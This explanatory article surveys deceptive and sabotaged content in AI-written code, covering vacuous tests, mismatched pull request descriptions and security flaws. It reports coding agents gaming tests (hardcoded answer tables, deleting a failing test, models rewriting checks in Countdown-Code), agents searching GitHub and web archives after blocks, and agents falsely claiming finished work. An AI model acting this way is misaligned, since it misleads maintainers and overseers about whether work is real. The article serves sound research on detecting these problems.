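# Deceptive and sabotaged content in AI-written software, and how well it can be detected

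## What deceptive content in software is

Deceptive content in software is any part of a software project that causes a reader to believe something false about what the software does, or an automatic check to give a false result about it. It can be in any of the project's artifacts, which include the code, tests, comments, manuals, settings, and written descriptions of each change. AI models now write all of these, often within a single task, so one model may write a function, the test for it, and a note to tell a colleague that the test passed.

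Unlike common usage in philosophy, this definition does not require intent. Thomas Carson's *Lying, deception, and related concepts* defines deceiving as, roughly, causing false beliefs on purpose. The dictionary definition of lying also requires an intention to deceive, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* finds that definition inadequate. Software needs the wider definition because reviewers see a false comment long before they learn why it is there, and often they never learn. Sabotage does require intent, since it means deliberately making software work against the people it should serve while it appears to serve them.

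A false impression, its cause, and an intent behind it are separate findings, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others. In 2005, for example, Harri Hursti discovered a flaw in Diebold voting machines. When reset, the machines checked that the total number of votes was zero, but not that each candidate's count was zero. One candidate could start with 500 votes and another with minus 500, and the check would pass. This badly designed check would give officials the false impression that the ballot box was empty. Scott Craver, a computer security researcher at Binghamton University who described the case to The Christian Science Monitor in *How developing and disguising software bugs can help cybersecurity*, regarded the flaw as unintentional.

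### How a change enters a project

A software change starts from a specification, a description of what the program should do, which may be a formal document or two sentences typed into a chat window. A developer or a coding agent (an AI model that reads, edits and runs software over many steps) writes code to meet the specification. Tests are small programs that run the code on a known input and compare the result with the correct one. The agent can see and run visible tests while it works, but held-out tests are hidden from it and used only to judge the result.

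The change still has to get into the shared copy of the software. *About pull requests* describes the usual process on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code. The author works on a branch, an isolated copy of the project, and saves the work there in steps called commits. The author then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main code, with a written description. Automated checks build the software and run its tests. Reviewers read and comment on the diff, which shows the lines that the change adds and removes. A maintainer, who decides which changes enter the project, then merges or rejects the pull request. The description and discussion remain as a record of what changed and why.

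Reviewers take much of a change on trust because they seldom have time to work out what it does from its diff alone. A green tick beside the automated checks means that the tests passed, whatever they contain. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) describe the written description of an agent's change as the main channel to the human reviewer. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) say that much of the trust in coding agents depends on passing tests, which the agents often wrote themselves.

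### What each kind of artifact can misstate

Programmers navigate a large codebase by its function names and read the code inside only a few functions. A name that does not match its function's code is therefore a false statement that people rarely check. In *DeepIaC*, Borovits, Dalla Palma and colleagues (2020) call recurring inconsistencies among the name, documentation and implementation of a piece of code linguistic anti-patterns. They looked for these in scripts that set up and manage computing environments.

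*IDEAL* (Peruma, Arnaoudova and Newman, 2021) describes a tool that looks for 19 naming problems in ordinary programs. One is a comment that states the opposite of the method below it. Another is a method whose name begins with a word like "check" or "validate" but which neither returns an answer nor raises an error. The tool flagged 446 such methods in four popular open-source systems. The researchers inspected 166 of them by hand and found that 165 fitted the description. Some may be harmless, since a method can record its result somewhere else. The releases date from 2020 and 2021, before coding agents were in general use, so human programmers also write methods whose names don't match what they do.

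Comments and manuals can describe behavior the code doesn't have, such as an option nobody built or a safety check someone removed. The computer ignores comments when it runs a program, so a wrong comment doesn't break anything.

Deceptive content takes the most varied forms in tests, because a pass looks the same whatever the test checked. Tests check code with assertions, which are lines stating what must be true of the result. *ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models rebuild programs from scratch, lists warning signs of tests that wrong code would probably pass. The signs include having no assertions and asserting only that true is true. Tests written by human programmers can have similar flaws. *RTj* (2019), a tool for Java projects, found 427 "rotten green" tests, which pass although some or all of their assertions never run. In one test from the data-processing project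 Apache Flink, the assertions would run only under a condition that was always false.

A less serious fault is an assertion that runs but checks almost nothing, such as only that a result exists. Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Test Presence*, classified the assertions in Python test files from open-source projects and rated 85.37 percent of the agents' assertions as strong, against 88.1 percent of the humans'. They judged the text of the tests without running them, so the small gap is weak evidence of a difference. Agents also write files that look like tests but mostly print values. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) counted more print statements than assertions.

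Pasternak and colleagues used the most direct method, which is to run the tests. They had three coding agents write test suites for 240 open-source projects, then replaced the body of every function with a stub that does nothing. A test that still passes is "vacuous", since it passes whether or not the function does anything. Depending on the agent, between 8 and 14 percent of the agents' tests were vacuous, compared with 11 percent of the tests written by the projects' human authors. On average, the difference between agents and humans was indistinguishable from zero. The method also counts a sensible test as vacuous if the correct result in the case it tests happens to be nothing.

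*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, gives an example of tests that look sound but pass even when the function they test does nothing. GPT-5.4 was asked to write tests for a function that processes incoming mail in the document archive paperless-ngx. It chose a mailbox whose messages the program had already seen. Its tests asserted that the function returned zero, that a counter of calls stood at zero and that the mailbox held two messages. These assertions are correct for the real function, but they also held when the researchers replaced the entire function with a line that returns zero. The reference tests failed on this replacement because they used cases where the function has a visible effect, such as a deletion that reduces the mailbox from three messages to one.

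A description can overstate or understate what a code change does. Message-code inconsistency is a mismatch between what the description states and what the change does. Gong and colleagues found eight types of it in agents' pull requests, including "phantom changes", where the description claims work that is not in the diff, and descriptions that leave out significant changes or consist of boilerplate. Their first advice to reviewers is to check that the diff is not empty, which suggests that the cause can be mundane.

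### A sorting function that does not sort

Suppose a specification asks for a function that puts any list of numbers in ascending order, and the project has three visible tests. An agent hands in this:

```
def sort_numbers(items):
    # Sorts any list of numbers, smallest first.
    answers = {(3, 1, 2): [1, 2, 3], (5, 4): [4, 5], (2, 2, 1): [1, 2, 2]}
    return answers.get(tuple(items), items)
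```

The line that begins with "answers" stores the correct results for the three tests. The last line looks up the input list among them and returns it unchanged if there is no match. The pull request's entire description is "All tests pass."

The description is true, since anyone who runs the three tests will see them pass. The comment is false, because the function rearranges only three particular lists, and the function's name is misleading in the same way. The description may still do more damage than the comment, because a reviewer takes passing tests as evidence that the function sorts, when these tests show only that it can repeat three stored answers. A definition of deceptive content that required a false statement would not cover the description.

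A fourth test would probably expose the function, depending on the list it used. Given 9, 7, 8, the function returns 9, 7, 8, and the test fails. Given 1, 2, 3, 4, it also returns the list unchanged, but the test passes because the list is already in order. A failing test would prove the comment false, but it wouldn't show why the agent wrote the function that way. The agent might have forgotten to replace a placeholder, taken a shortcut to pass the three tests, or done something worse.

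### How an artifact differs from an answer in conversation

A chatbot's wrong answer usually reaches one person, who knows what the question was and can ask again. The sorting function stays in the project, so deceptive content in it can keep causing harm, including to people who had no part in the task. Other programs may call the function thousands of times a day with nobody watching. A programmer who joins two years later, or the next coding agent to work on the file, will read the comment without having seen the original exchange between the person who gave the task and the agent that wrote the code. GitHub lists a preserved history among the benefits of pull requests, but that history keeps false descriptions as well as true ones.

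A software artifact, such as a sorting function, is in one respect easier to check than a chatbot's account of a historical event, because someone who doubts it can run it instead of looking for evidence elsewhere. Reviewers can also compare one artifact with another. In the test-writing tasks of *SWE Atlas*, each agent had to submit a list of the tests it had added, and an LLM judge, a language model that classifies another model's work, compared the list with the actual tests. Most models did well on that comparison but had more trouble writing tests that fail when the code is broken. The strictest check is formal verification, a computer-checked proof that a program has a stated property.

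When a comment and the code disagree, the mismatch does not by itself show which is wrong. The comment may accurately record what the specification asked for, in which case the code is wrong.

### The Underhanded C Contest

Programmers were disguising malicious code as honest mistakes well before AI wrote code. Craver started the Underhanded C Contest in 2005, and it offered prizes for such code, with gaps, until 2015. C is a widely used language that gives programmers direct control of memory and few safeguards. Each edition set a simple data-processing task and a misdeed to hide in the code, such as miscounting votes or shaving money from financial transactions. According to the contest's *About* page, entries had to be "as readable, clear, innocent and straightforward as possible" yet fail at their apparent function and get past other programmers who inspected them.

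Under the 2014 rules of the Underhanded C Contest, published in *The 7th Underhanded C Contest is now Open* (Craver, 2014), short and readable entries earned more points because it is harder to hide a bug in them. Bugs also earned more points if their author could plausibly pass them off as innocent programming errors once someone found them.

Craver's inspiration was a 2004 contest for vote-counting programs that miscount only on election day, so that earlier testing would not catch them. Such hidden behavior, which appears only under a condition its maker chose, is called a backdoor, and the term applies to AI models as well as programs. In the Underhanded C Contest's *FAQ*, Craver says the contest exists to find out what underhanded tactics can do and what makes them possible. He concludes that software needs "more code review, not less", and rejects the idea that the contest discredits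 open-source software. For the 2015 contest, he partnered with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works against the spread of nuclear weapons, on a task about software that two countries must both trust to verify a disarmament treaty.

Craver told The Christian Science Monitor that fewer than half of the entries would fool him in a real-world inspection, and that many were suspiciously long for such a simple task. Wheeler (2020) was also fairly hopeful in *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses. Many of the samples he collected from this and similar contests exploited mistakes that developers already make by accident, and he thought a small set of simple countermeasures could reduce the risk significantly. He excluded obfuscated code because it is visibly hard to read, and reviewers can refuse to trust it for that reason alone.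 The danger also exists outside contests. In 2003 an attacker tried to slip underhanded code into Linux, the widely used operating system.

The 2014 rules also asked entrants to submit an explanation with their code so the judges could learn what the author had meant to do, but a maintainer doesn't get such an explanation.

### Four views of where it comes from

An AI model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working out what to do, may provide some evidence of its intent, but whether that text is a reliable guide is disputed. There are four main views of where deceptive content comes from. They are compatible, and a single project could contain examples of all four, but they differ on which cause matters most and therefore on which defense should come first.

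One view is that most deceptive content in AI-written software is error. On this view, the agent that wrote the sorting function put in a placeholder, lost track of it during a long task, and described the work it had planned as if it were done. The remedy is then careful review and better tools, much as for human mistakes. A second view is that the main problem is the tests. If training rewards a model for passing them, the model may learn reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used to judge the work without doing the work itself. The remedies are then held-out tests and changes to training.

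Other researchers worry most about outsiders. An attacker could plant examples in a model's training data, a technique called data poisoning, to make the model write flawed code when a chosen condition arises. The defense is to control where data and models come from. The fourth view is that the model itself may sabotage the software to pursue an aim its developers did not give it. Anyone who takes that seriously has to treat the agent as an untrusted member of the team, even if its past work has been good, and monitor its actions as well as the work it submits.

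## The view that most of it is error

A language model can write "this fixes the bug" as easily before checking as after. The simplest account of deceptive content in AI-written software is that coding agents check their work too little, so their comments, descriptions and reports often describe the work as planned, whether or not it turned out that way.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a collection of real conversations between developers and agents. A user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that creates the tables, and told the user that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program look for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent looked at the routine again only after the user objected, and found that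 the routine discarded every block of database commands because each began with a comment. The agent had edited the code, but running it once would have shown that the edit achieved nothing.

If carelessness is the main cause, agents should also make false statements that don't benefit them, such as reports that omit work they did. Their mistakes should resemble the ones people make, and should become rarer when something forces a check.

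### Descriptions that do not match the change

Gong and colleagues looked for mismatches in 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. They took them from AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests on GitHub, and kept to projects that more than 100 users had starred. They gave each pull request a similarity score between 0 and 1:

similarity = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

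Scope measures how well the length of the description suits the size of the change. File type checks whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests, appear in the diff, and it has the most weight because it is the most concrete evidence. Task type measures how well the wording fits the task's label, such as "bug fix" or "feature".

The researchers counted a pull request as badly mismatched if it scored below 0.61. A description that gets zero for file type can score at most 0.6, so it always falls below the cutoff, while a zero for scope or task type is not enough by itself. The score does not depend on what the code does when it runs, so a pull request that adds a broken sorting function and describes it as a working one could score a perfect 1.

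By this measure, 406 pull requests, or 1.7 percent, were badly mismatched. The rate ranged from 0.4 percent for the agent Devin to 8.7 percent for GitHub Copilot. It was highest for routine chores (4.0 percent) and lowest for documentation and tests (1.0 percent each).

Two annotators then sorted 432 wholly or partly mismatched pull requests by type. The most common type, at 45.4 percent, described changes that the agent never made. Another 22.0 percent understated the change, and 18.8 percent were placeholders or boilerplate. Neither of these two types makes an agent look good. Gong and colleagues tell reviewers to watch for phrases like "I'm starting to work on it", which would fit an agent that announces a plan and then stalls.

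Maintainers accepted 28.3 percent of the badly mismatched pull requests and 80.0 percent of the rest. Accepted pull requests took an average of 55.8 hours to merge if they were badly mismatched and 16.0 hours if they weren't. Much of the gap in acceptance comes from Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 badly mismatched pull requests and had only 3.4 percent of those accepted. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62 percent and a little over 82 percent. Much of the gap in merge time comes from three pull requests. The 55.8 hours is an average over 115 pull requests, but the paper's breakdown by agent covers only 112 of them, which averaged about 34 hours, so the other three must have taken weeks. Even so, bad mismatches were still linked to lower acceptance and slower merging after the researchers controlled for the agent, the task and the size of the change.

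The reliability of the 1.7 percent figure depends on the accuracy of the score. Two of the researchers read 600 pull requests and labeled each as aligned, partly aligned or misaligned. Measured against those labels, the score had a precision of 0.742, so about three quarters of the pull requests it flagged were misaligned. Its recall was 0.548, so it flagged just over half of the misaligned ones. These ratios correspond to 42 misaligned pull requests, of which the score flagged 23 and missed 19, and 8 false alarms.

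Correcting the count with these numbers requires weighting, because the 600 were not a random sample. The researchers stratified them by score band, agent and kind of task, and low scores ended up over-represented. The score flagged about 5 percent of the sample but under 2 percent of the full set, so on average a flagged pull request in the sample stands for 13 in the full set and an unflagged one for 40. About 301 of the 406 would be real mismatches, and adding the 19 misses, weighted this way, brings the total to about 4.6 percent. Without the weighting, the 301 would be 54.8 percent of all mismatches, for a total of about 550, or 2.4 percent.

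That figure is no more reliable, because the misses may cluster just above the threshold, in a band the sample may also over-represent. A sound correction would require knowing what share of the full set falls in each band. The researchers also chose the threshold because it performed well on labeled data, which probably makes both ratios look better than they are, and they counted partly aligned descriptions as aligned. So 1.7 percent is a rough estimate of how common the blatant cases are.

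### How agents compare with people

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, report more favorable results from the same collection. They compared the descriptions with the diffs in 24,014 merged pull requests by agents and 5,081 by people. They mainly used two language models that convert text into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. The average similarity was 0.936 for agents and 0.929 for people with one model, and 0.825 and 0.782 with the other. They conclude that agents' descriptions are generally consistent with their edits.

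This is weaker evidence of honesty than it sounds. The study covers only merged pull requests, and maintainers had rejected most of the pull requests that Gong and colleagues flagged. A false description can also be similar in meaning to the change, as when it says a password check was added and the diff removes one. When Gong and colleagues tried a similarity method as an alternative to their score, it flagged 60 percent of all pull requests, and only about one in twelve of its flags on the labeled sample was right. Ogenrwot and Businge do show that agents' descriptions stay on the subject of the change about as well as people's do.

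For comments, an older comparison favors the models more clearly. In *Large Language Models are Qualified Benchmark Builders*, Yang, Mao and colleagues (2025) took 4,985 functions from Java projects and had six models write a one-sentence comment for each (GPT-4 Turbo did best). A classifier that detects comments inconsistent with their code flagged 15.05 percent of the human comments, but only 0.52 to 3.95 percent of the models'.

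The classifier was wrong on about 13 percent of its own test data, so the exact rates are unreliable. But people who rated a sample of the comments without knowing who wrote them also found the models' comments more consistent with the code. On a five-point scale, human comments averaged 3.35 and the models' comments between 3.44 and 4.02. The models had an easier task, because they described finished code that they could see, while a programmer's comment may have been correct when it was written and become wrong as the code around it changed.

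Agents' documentation can go out of date in the same way. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (De Michele and Tantithamthavorn, 2026) found that 63.2 percent of 29,669 agent pull requests changed code without changing any documentation file. Many of those changes will have needed no new documentation, and the study had no human figure for comparison. The neglect tends to last, though. When an agent changed a file without updating documentation, a later change to that file came with a documentation update within 90 days in only 24 percent of cases, compared with 48 percent when the agent had updated documentation too.

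### Claims about finished work

Agents are much less accurate when they report to the person who set the task, as they do in daily work, than when they write pull request descriptions for strangers. Yang, He and colleagues compared 435 such reports to task-setters, from randomly chosen sessions, with logs of the agent's actions. In 162 of them (37.24 percent), at least one claim contradicted the logs or went beyond what they could support. This doesn't refute the 1.7 percent, because the two studies counted differently. A report can contain a dozen claims, and one bad one was enough to count it, whereas Gong and colleagues scored each description as a whole and by crude signs.

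*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, gives a closer view of how little some agents check. Nine final reports conflicted with the logs, and in all nine the agent said the work was complete. Six of the nine came from tasks where the agent had to build something new, and in four of those the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program produced the right output on both practice cases, but the file it handed in differed from every version it had run. None of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion conflicted with the logs.

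Other agents check their work, but too narrowly. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten models and found that in 59 percent of failed requests, the tests the agent ran had passed. Those agents had some reason to believe their work was good.

Yang, He and colleagues also classified 339 false or unsupported claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted. Of these, 69.3 percent overstated success, which is awkward for this view. Part of the imbalance may come from how the claims were selected, since users have more reason to challenge a false report of success than a false report of failure. Carelessness could explain some of the rest, because an agent that skips the check can only report what it planned to do, and plans assume success. But a model that had learned in training that confident reports are approved would produce the same pattern.

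Some cases are hard to explain as a missing check. Two of a set of reviews in *AgentLens* (2026), which evaluates coding agents by their full work logs, described final reports in which the agent claimed clean tests or code analysis although its own log recorded failures. Such cases seem to be uncommon. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) put 14 agent setups into small projects that each contained a tempting shortcut. Most setups had no runs out of 12 in which they took the shortcut and reported the job as done, and the worst had two.

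*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents, confirmed 13 cases in which an agent claimed more than it had done. In one, the agent reported that its single test passed, but the code failed all three hidden tests. A search of 504 steps for signs of tampering found no tests that agents had marked to be skipped.

### Security flaws that nobody asked for

When insecure code does what the user wanted and passes the tests, people wrongly conclude that it is ready.

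*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark built from 186 features that human programmers first wrote insecurely and later repaired. An agent gets the project with the feature removed and is asked to write it, without being told about the flaw. One set of tests checks whether the feature works, and another checks whether it has the old flaw. Claude 4 Sonnet in the SWE-agent framework produced working features most often, in 57 percent of tasks, but the feature was both working and secure in only 11.8 percent of tasks.

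One task was to write the password check for Django, a framework for building websites. The secure version does extra work when an account has no usable password, so that every attempt takes about the same time. The agent's version returned immediately in that case, so an attacker could use the difference in timing to work out which usernames exist. A test that only checks whether the right password is accepted would not catch this.

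Newer models write working code far more often, but most of that code still has the security flaw. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a July 2026 test of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two of Google's Gemini models on 200 tasks from SusVibes and an older benchmark of short code samples. The models wrote working code 83 to 95 percent of the time, up from 44 to 61 percent for an earlier generation. Only 24 to 36 percent of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw.

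Checkmarx, which sells software security products and so gains from such a result, paid for the test. According to Checkmarx's *Capability Without Security*, Checkmarx also initiated the test, but The Weather Report, the research organization that ran it, controlled the design and conclusions.

When asked directly, the models could usually name the right defense, and in several cases a model wrote the exact defense into its planning notes and then left it out of the code. The effect of adding checks fits carelessness better than intent, though the question of intent needs other evidence. A general instruction to follow good security practice improved results by only 1 to 8 percentage points on the SusVibes tasks. When the model had to list the likely threats before writing any code, 43 to 49 percent of answers were working and secure, and a separate security review afterwards raised this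 to between 47 and 56 percent. That is a large gain, but it took four to five times as much computation, and about half of the tasks still failed.

Agents also make insecure choices while they work. Kozak, Zilouchian Moghaddam and Sivaraman (2025), in *When Developer Aid Becomes Security Debt*, gave an agent 93 setup jobs, such as configuring a database, and ran it on five models. They used a language model to classify more than 12,000 of its actions. Fewer than 2 percent of the actions were insecure on average, but 21 percent of the runs contained at least one insecure action. The most common problem was exposing a secret, for instance by writing a password into a script.

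The true numbers are probably higher. The researchers tuned the detector on 500 actions that experts had labeled by hand, and even on those it found only 11 of the 18 insecure ones, though it raised no false alarms. Runs with an insecure action also completed the task less often (for GPT-4.1, 31.2 percent of the time against 55.3 percent for other runs), as one would expect if the agent was struggling. When the researchers sent the detector's warning back to the agent, the agent corrected 70.1 percent of the insecure actions on average.

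None of these tests measures how people would do, and SusVibes cannot, because it contains only features that a human programmer got wrong the first time. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compares agents with people on real pull requests by searching the added lines for "security smells", patterns that often signal a weakness. At least one smell appeared in 2.9 percent of the agents' pull requests and 4.6 percent of the human ones. Claude Code did worse than people, at 9.5 percent, but its pull requests were also several times longer. Projects later undid 11.5 percent of the merged human changes, 6.1 percent of OpenAI Codex's and 14.5 percent of Devin's.

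In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026) found a security smell in a much higher share of agent pull requests, 38.9 percent. They looked only at high-risk files, such as the settings that control how software is built, and had two language models judge them. Most of the smells were failures to specify the exact version of an outside component, which Kraishan did not look for. They also traced 74 genuine leaked passwords and keys and found that people had introduced 67.6 percent of them.

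On this evidence, agents' security mistakes are ordinary and no more common than people's. But five of these studies, from Gong and colleagues to Sakib and colleagues, used AIDev, so they are less independent than they look. AIDev's pull requests date from December 2024 to August 2025, and Codex wrote more than half of them.

### Whether the cause matters to the person misled

A false statement does the same harm to a maintainer who relies on it whether it was an error or a lie. For example, a maintainer will probably look less closely at a change if its description says that the agent tested it. Many changes already get little attention. Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, found reviewers' comments on only 7,408 of 33,596 agent pull requests. Half of Codex's completed pull requests were merged or closed within about a minute. Sakib and colleagues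 found that human and automated review had missed 81.1 percent of the leaked passwords and keys before they entered the project.

The reply is that careless mistakes occur throughout a program, many of them where a test or a quick reading will find them, whereas a saboteur can place flaws where reviewers are likely to miss them. Suppose that each reviewer misses half of all flaws. If their misses are independent, only a quarter of flaws get past two reviewers, and an eighth get past three. But a flaw designed to look innocent may get past all three for the same reason. Entrants to the Underhanded C Contest tried to write such flaws.

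This works less well for the mistakes that are left after review. Tests and reviewers remove the flaws they can catch, so the rest are ones they tend to miss, even though nobody hid them on purpose. Every flaw in SusVibes once got into a real project this way. The checks are also not always independent, because an agent that misreads a specification and then writes its own tests is likely to build the same misreading into both the code and the tests.

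A careless agent at least doesn't try to evade tests. If a team adds a timing test for password checks, the agent will keep failing it at a rate the team can measure, while a saboteur would look for a weakness the test doesn't cover.

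## The view that it comes from optimizing for tests

Developers use test results to train AI models and then to judge the models' work. On this view, that is why the models produce unfinished software that passes its tests. It would also help explain why most of the false claims that Yang, He and colleagues collected overstated success.

### How a test suite becomes the target

Models learn much of their coding skill through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program scores the attempts. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the usual setup. The developer takes a real project as it stood just before someone fixed a bug, gives the model a description of the bug, and withholds the tests that check the fix. The model attempts the task, often several times. An attempt that passes the tests earns a reward, and training makes whatever the model did in that attempt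 more likely. Nobody has to read the code, so developers can repeat this on a very large number of tasks.

The procedure rewards any attempt that passes the tests, whether or not it is a real fix. If one attempt in a hundred passes because the model found a flaw in the setup, training strengthens that behavior just as it would strengthen good programming. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers began to encounter reward hacking as they turned to reinforcement learning for tasks like software development.

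*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a case at the AI company Poolside. Over one weekend, a model in training jumped 20 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of real bugs that projects have since fixed. Its new score of about 64 percent would have put it first on the public ranking, but it had not improved on other benchmarks. The benchmark's copies of the projects still contained later versions of the code, and the model had learned to find the reference solution there. After the team removed those versions, agents looked for solutions on GitHub, and when the team blocked GitHub, the agents tried web archives and other sites.

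Tests can also become the target while an agent is working, with no further training. The agent writes some code, runs the visible tests, reads the failures and changes the code until everything passes. Each round favors changes that turn a failing test into a passing one, and deleting the test also removes the failure. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example from a study of 8,600 real coding sessions. An agent updating a project's tests could not get one of them to work, so it deleted that test and reported "Integration Tests Converted". Severe cases of misrepresented success appeared in about 2 percent of the sessions.

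### What SpecBench measured

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) measures how far a passing test suite can overstate the quality of a program. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent builds a complete system from a written specification and some starter code. The smallest system is a parser for JSON, a common data format, and the largest is the core of an operating system. The researchers' reference versions are about 1,500 and 110,000 lines long, respectively.

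Every task has two sets of tests. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine the same features as a user would. For a database, one visible test might check that the program can join two tables, and another might check that it can group rows. A held-out test might require it to join two tables, group the result by a column from one of them, and then filter the groups. The reference version passes both sets, so all the tasks are possible.

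The researchers define the reward hacking gap as

Δ = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

The average task has 59 visible and 93 held-out tests. If an agent passes all 59 visible tests and 60 of the 93 held-out ones, then Δ = 59/59 − 60/93 = 1 − 0.645, or about 0.35. Someone who saw only the visible results would overestimate the program's pass rate on realistic use by about 35 percentage points.

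The team ran three coding agents, Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, and tried OpenCode with several models. Nearly all the combinations of agent and model passed nearly all the visible tests, but their held-out results differed widely. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 had an average gap of 43 to 48 points under each of three methods for choosing which version of the program to improve next.

Gaps were larger in larger programs. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference version, though code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The worst gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines. Among tasks over 25,000 lines, it was 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one.

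The most blatant case was a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Codex used an existing compiler to get the correct outputs for the visible test programs and stored them in a 2,900-line table. Its own compiler looked up each test program in the table and returned the stored output instead of compiling the code. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

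Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones. The search program that managed the run dropped it in favor of the table, which passed more of the visible tests. A system that picks the version with the most passing tests can therefore discard an agent's honest work.

Giving the agents more rounds did not reliably shrink the gap. In an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues reprint, agents tried to speed up 43 routines for graphics chips. After 10 rounds, 26.4 percent of the routines ran faster in isolation but did not make a full training run any faster. After 100 rounds, the share was 57.8 percent. Some of those routines may have been too small a part of the full run to affect its speed.

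### Gaming the tests or failing at the task

Weaker models had larger gaps in SpecBench. They may have taken more shortcuts, but they may also have tried to connect the features and failed. Building features separately is easier than making them share information, so even a programmer who had never seen the tests might pass the visible set and fail the held-out one.

Zhao and colleagues reply that the held-out tests add no requirement, because the specification already calls for every combination and an agent that followed it would pass both sets. Failing the held-out tests does show that the software is defective and that its visible results are misleading, which is enough to make it deceptive content in the wide sense. It doesn't show why the agent fell short, since an agent can fail to meet a stated requirement without cheating.

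The researchers' inspection of the programs suggests that the failures came from inability, or at least from something milder than cheating. Deliberate exploits were rare. The most common failure was a program whose features worked separately but did not pass information to each other, which the researchers say is not deliberate reward hacking.

They also ran an experiment that helps separate the two explanations by letting agents see tests that combine features. If agents had neglected combinations only because no visible test covered them, the gap should have shrunk. On one database task it fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 held-out tests, so the drop is about three tests. On the C compiler it grew by 25 points. On several other tasks it barely changed, which suggests that the agents found the combinations hard to build whether or not they could see the tests.

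A gap between visible and held-out scores can also come from a requirement that nobody tested during development. The SpecBench team ran its C compiler tests on a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision for a separate project. That compiler handled every program correctly in the project's public suite of more than 900 C programs, but the suite did not check whether it rejected invalid ones. The compiler passed 97.8 percent of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3 percent of the held-out ones. Almost all the difference came from invalid programs that it should have rejected but accepted. The researchers call this reward hacking too, but a human team that never tested invalid programs could easily have made the same omission.

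Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests from real pull requests are written for one particular change, so they may reject a different solution that works. Human reviewers can accept such solutions, but they still find that test results overstate the quality of agents' work. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organization METR had four maintainers review 296 AI-written changes to three open-source projects, without telling them which changes came from AI. The maintainers would have refused about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68 percent of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had merged.

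Some of the changes were refused over style, and others because they did not fix the problem. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each with no feedback, so METR does not treat the result as a limit on what the agents can do.

Other researchers look for the gaming itself. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that held-out tests added little to what an LLM judge could detect.

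### How the habit forms in training

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a task in which a wrong answer cannot pass by accident. The model has to reach a target number by arithmetic, using each of a few given numbers exactly once. For example, it might have to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. The puzzle is in one file and the test that checks the answer is in another, and the model can edit both.

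During training, the model gets a "proxy reward" when the test passes. A separate check, not used in training, compares the answer with the original puzzle and gives a "true reward" if the answer is correct. A model that gets the proxy reward but not the true one must have altered the puzzle or the test, which the researchers count as reward hacking. A model that is merely bad at arithmetic fails the test and gets neither reward.

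The team trained eight small open models directly on the puzzles, and only two learned to cheat. It then added a step that many developers use, in which a model is first trained on worked examples from a stronger one. The team collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2 percent of these, fewer than 200, were cheats. When o4-mini couldn't find an answer, it had sometimes altered the test without being asked to.

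After seeing these examples, several models that had not learned to cheat before did so during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B eventually cheated on 96.3 percent of puzzles, and it solved fewer puzzles honestly as it cheated more. When the researchers first removed the cheats from the examples, the same model hardly ever cheated and solved about 78 percent of the puzzles. Some models were much less susceptible, and Llama 3.1 8B almost never cheated even after seeing the examples with cheats.

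Qwen2.5-7B seems to have learned from the examples how to cheat, as well as a tendency to do it. It rewrote the test so that the test always passed. A smaller Qwen model that had learned to cheat without examples changed the puzzle instead. When it could not reach the target of 57, it changed the target to 175, which it could reach.

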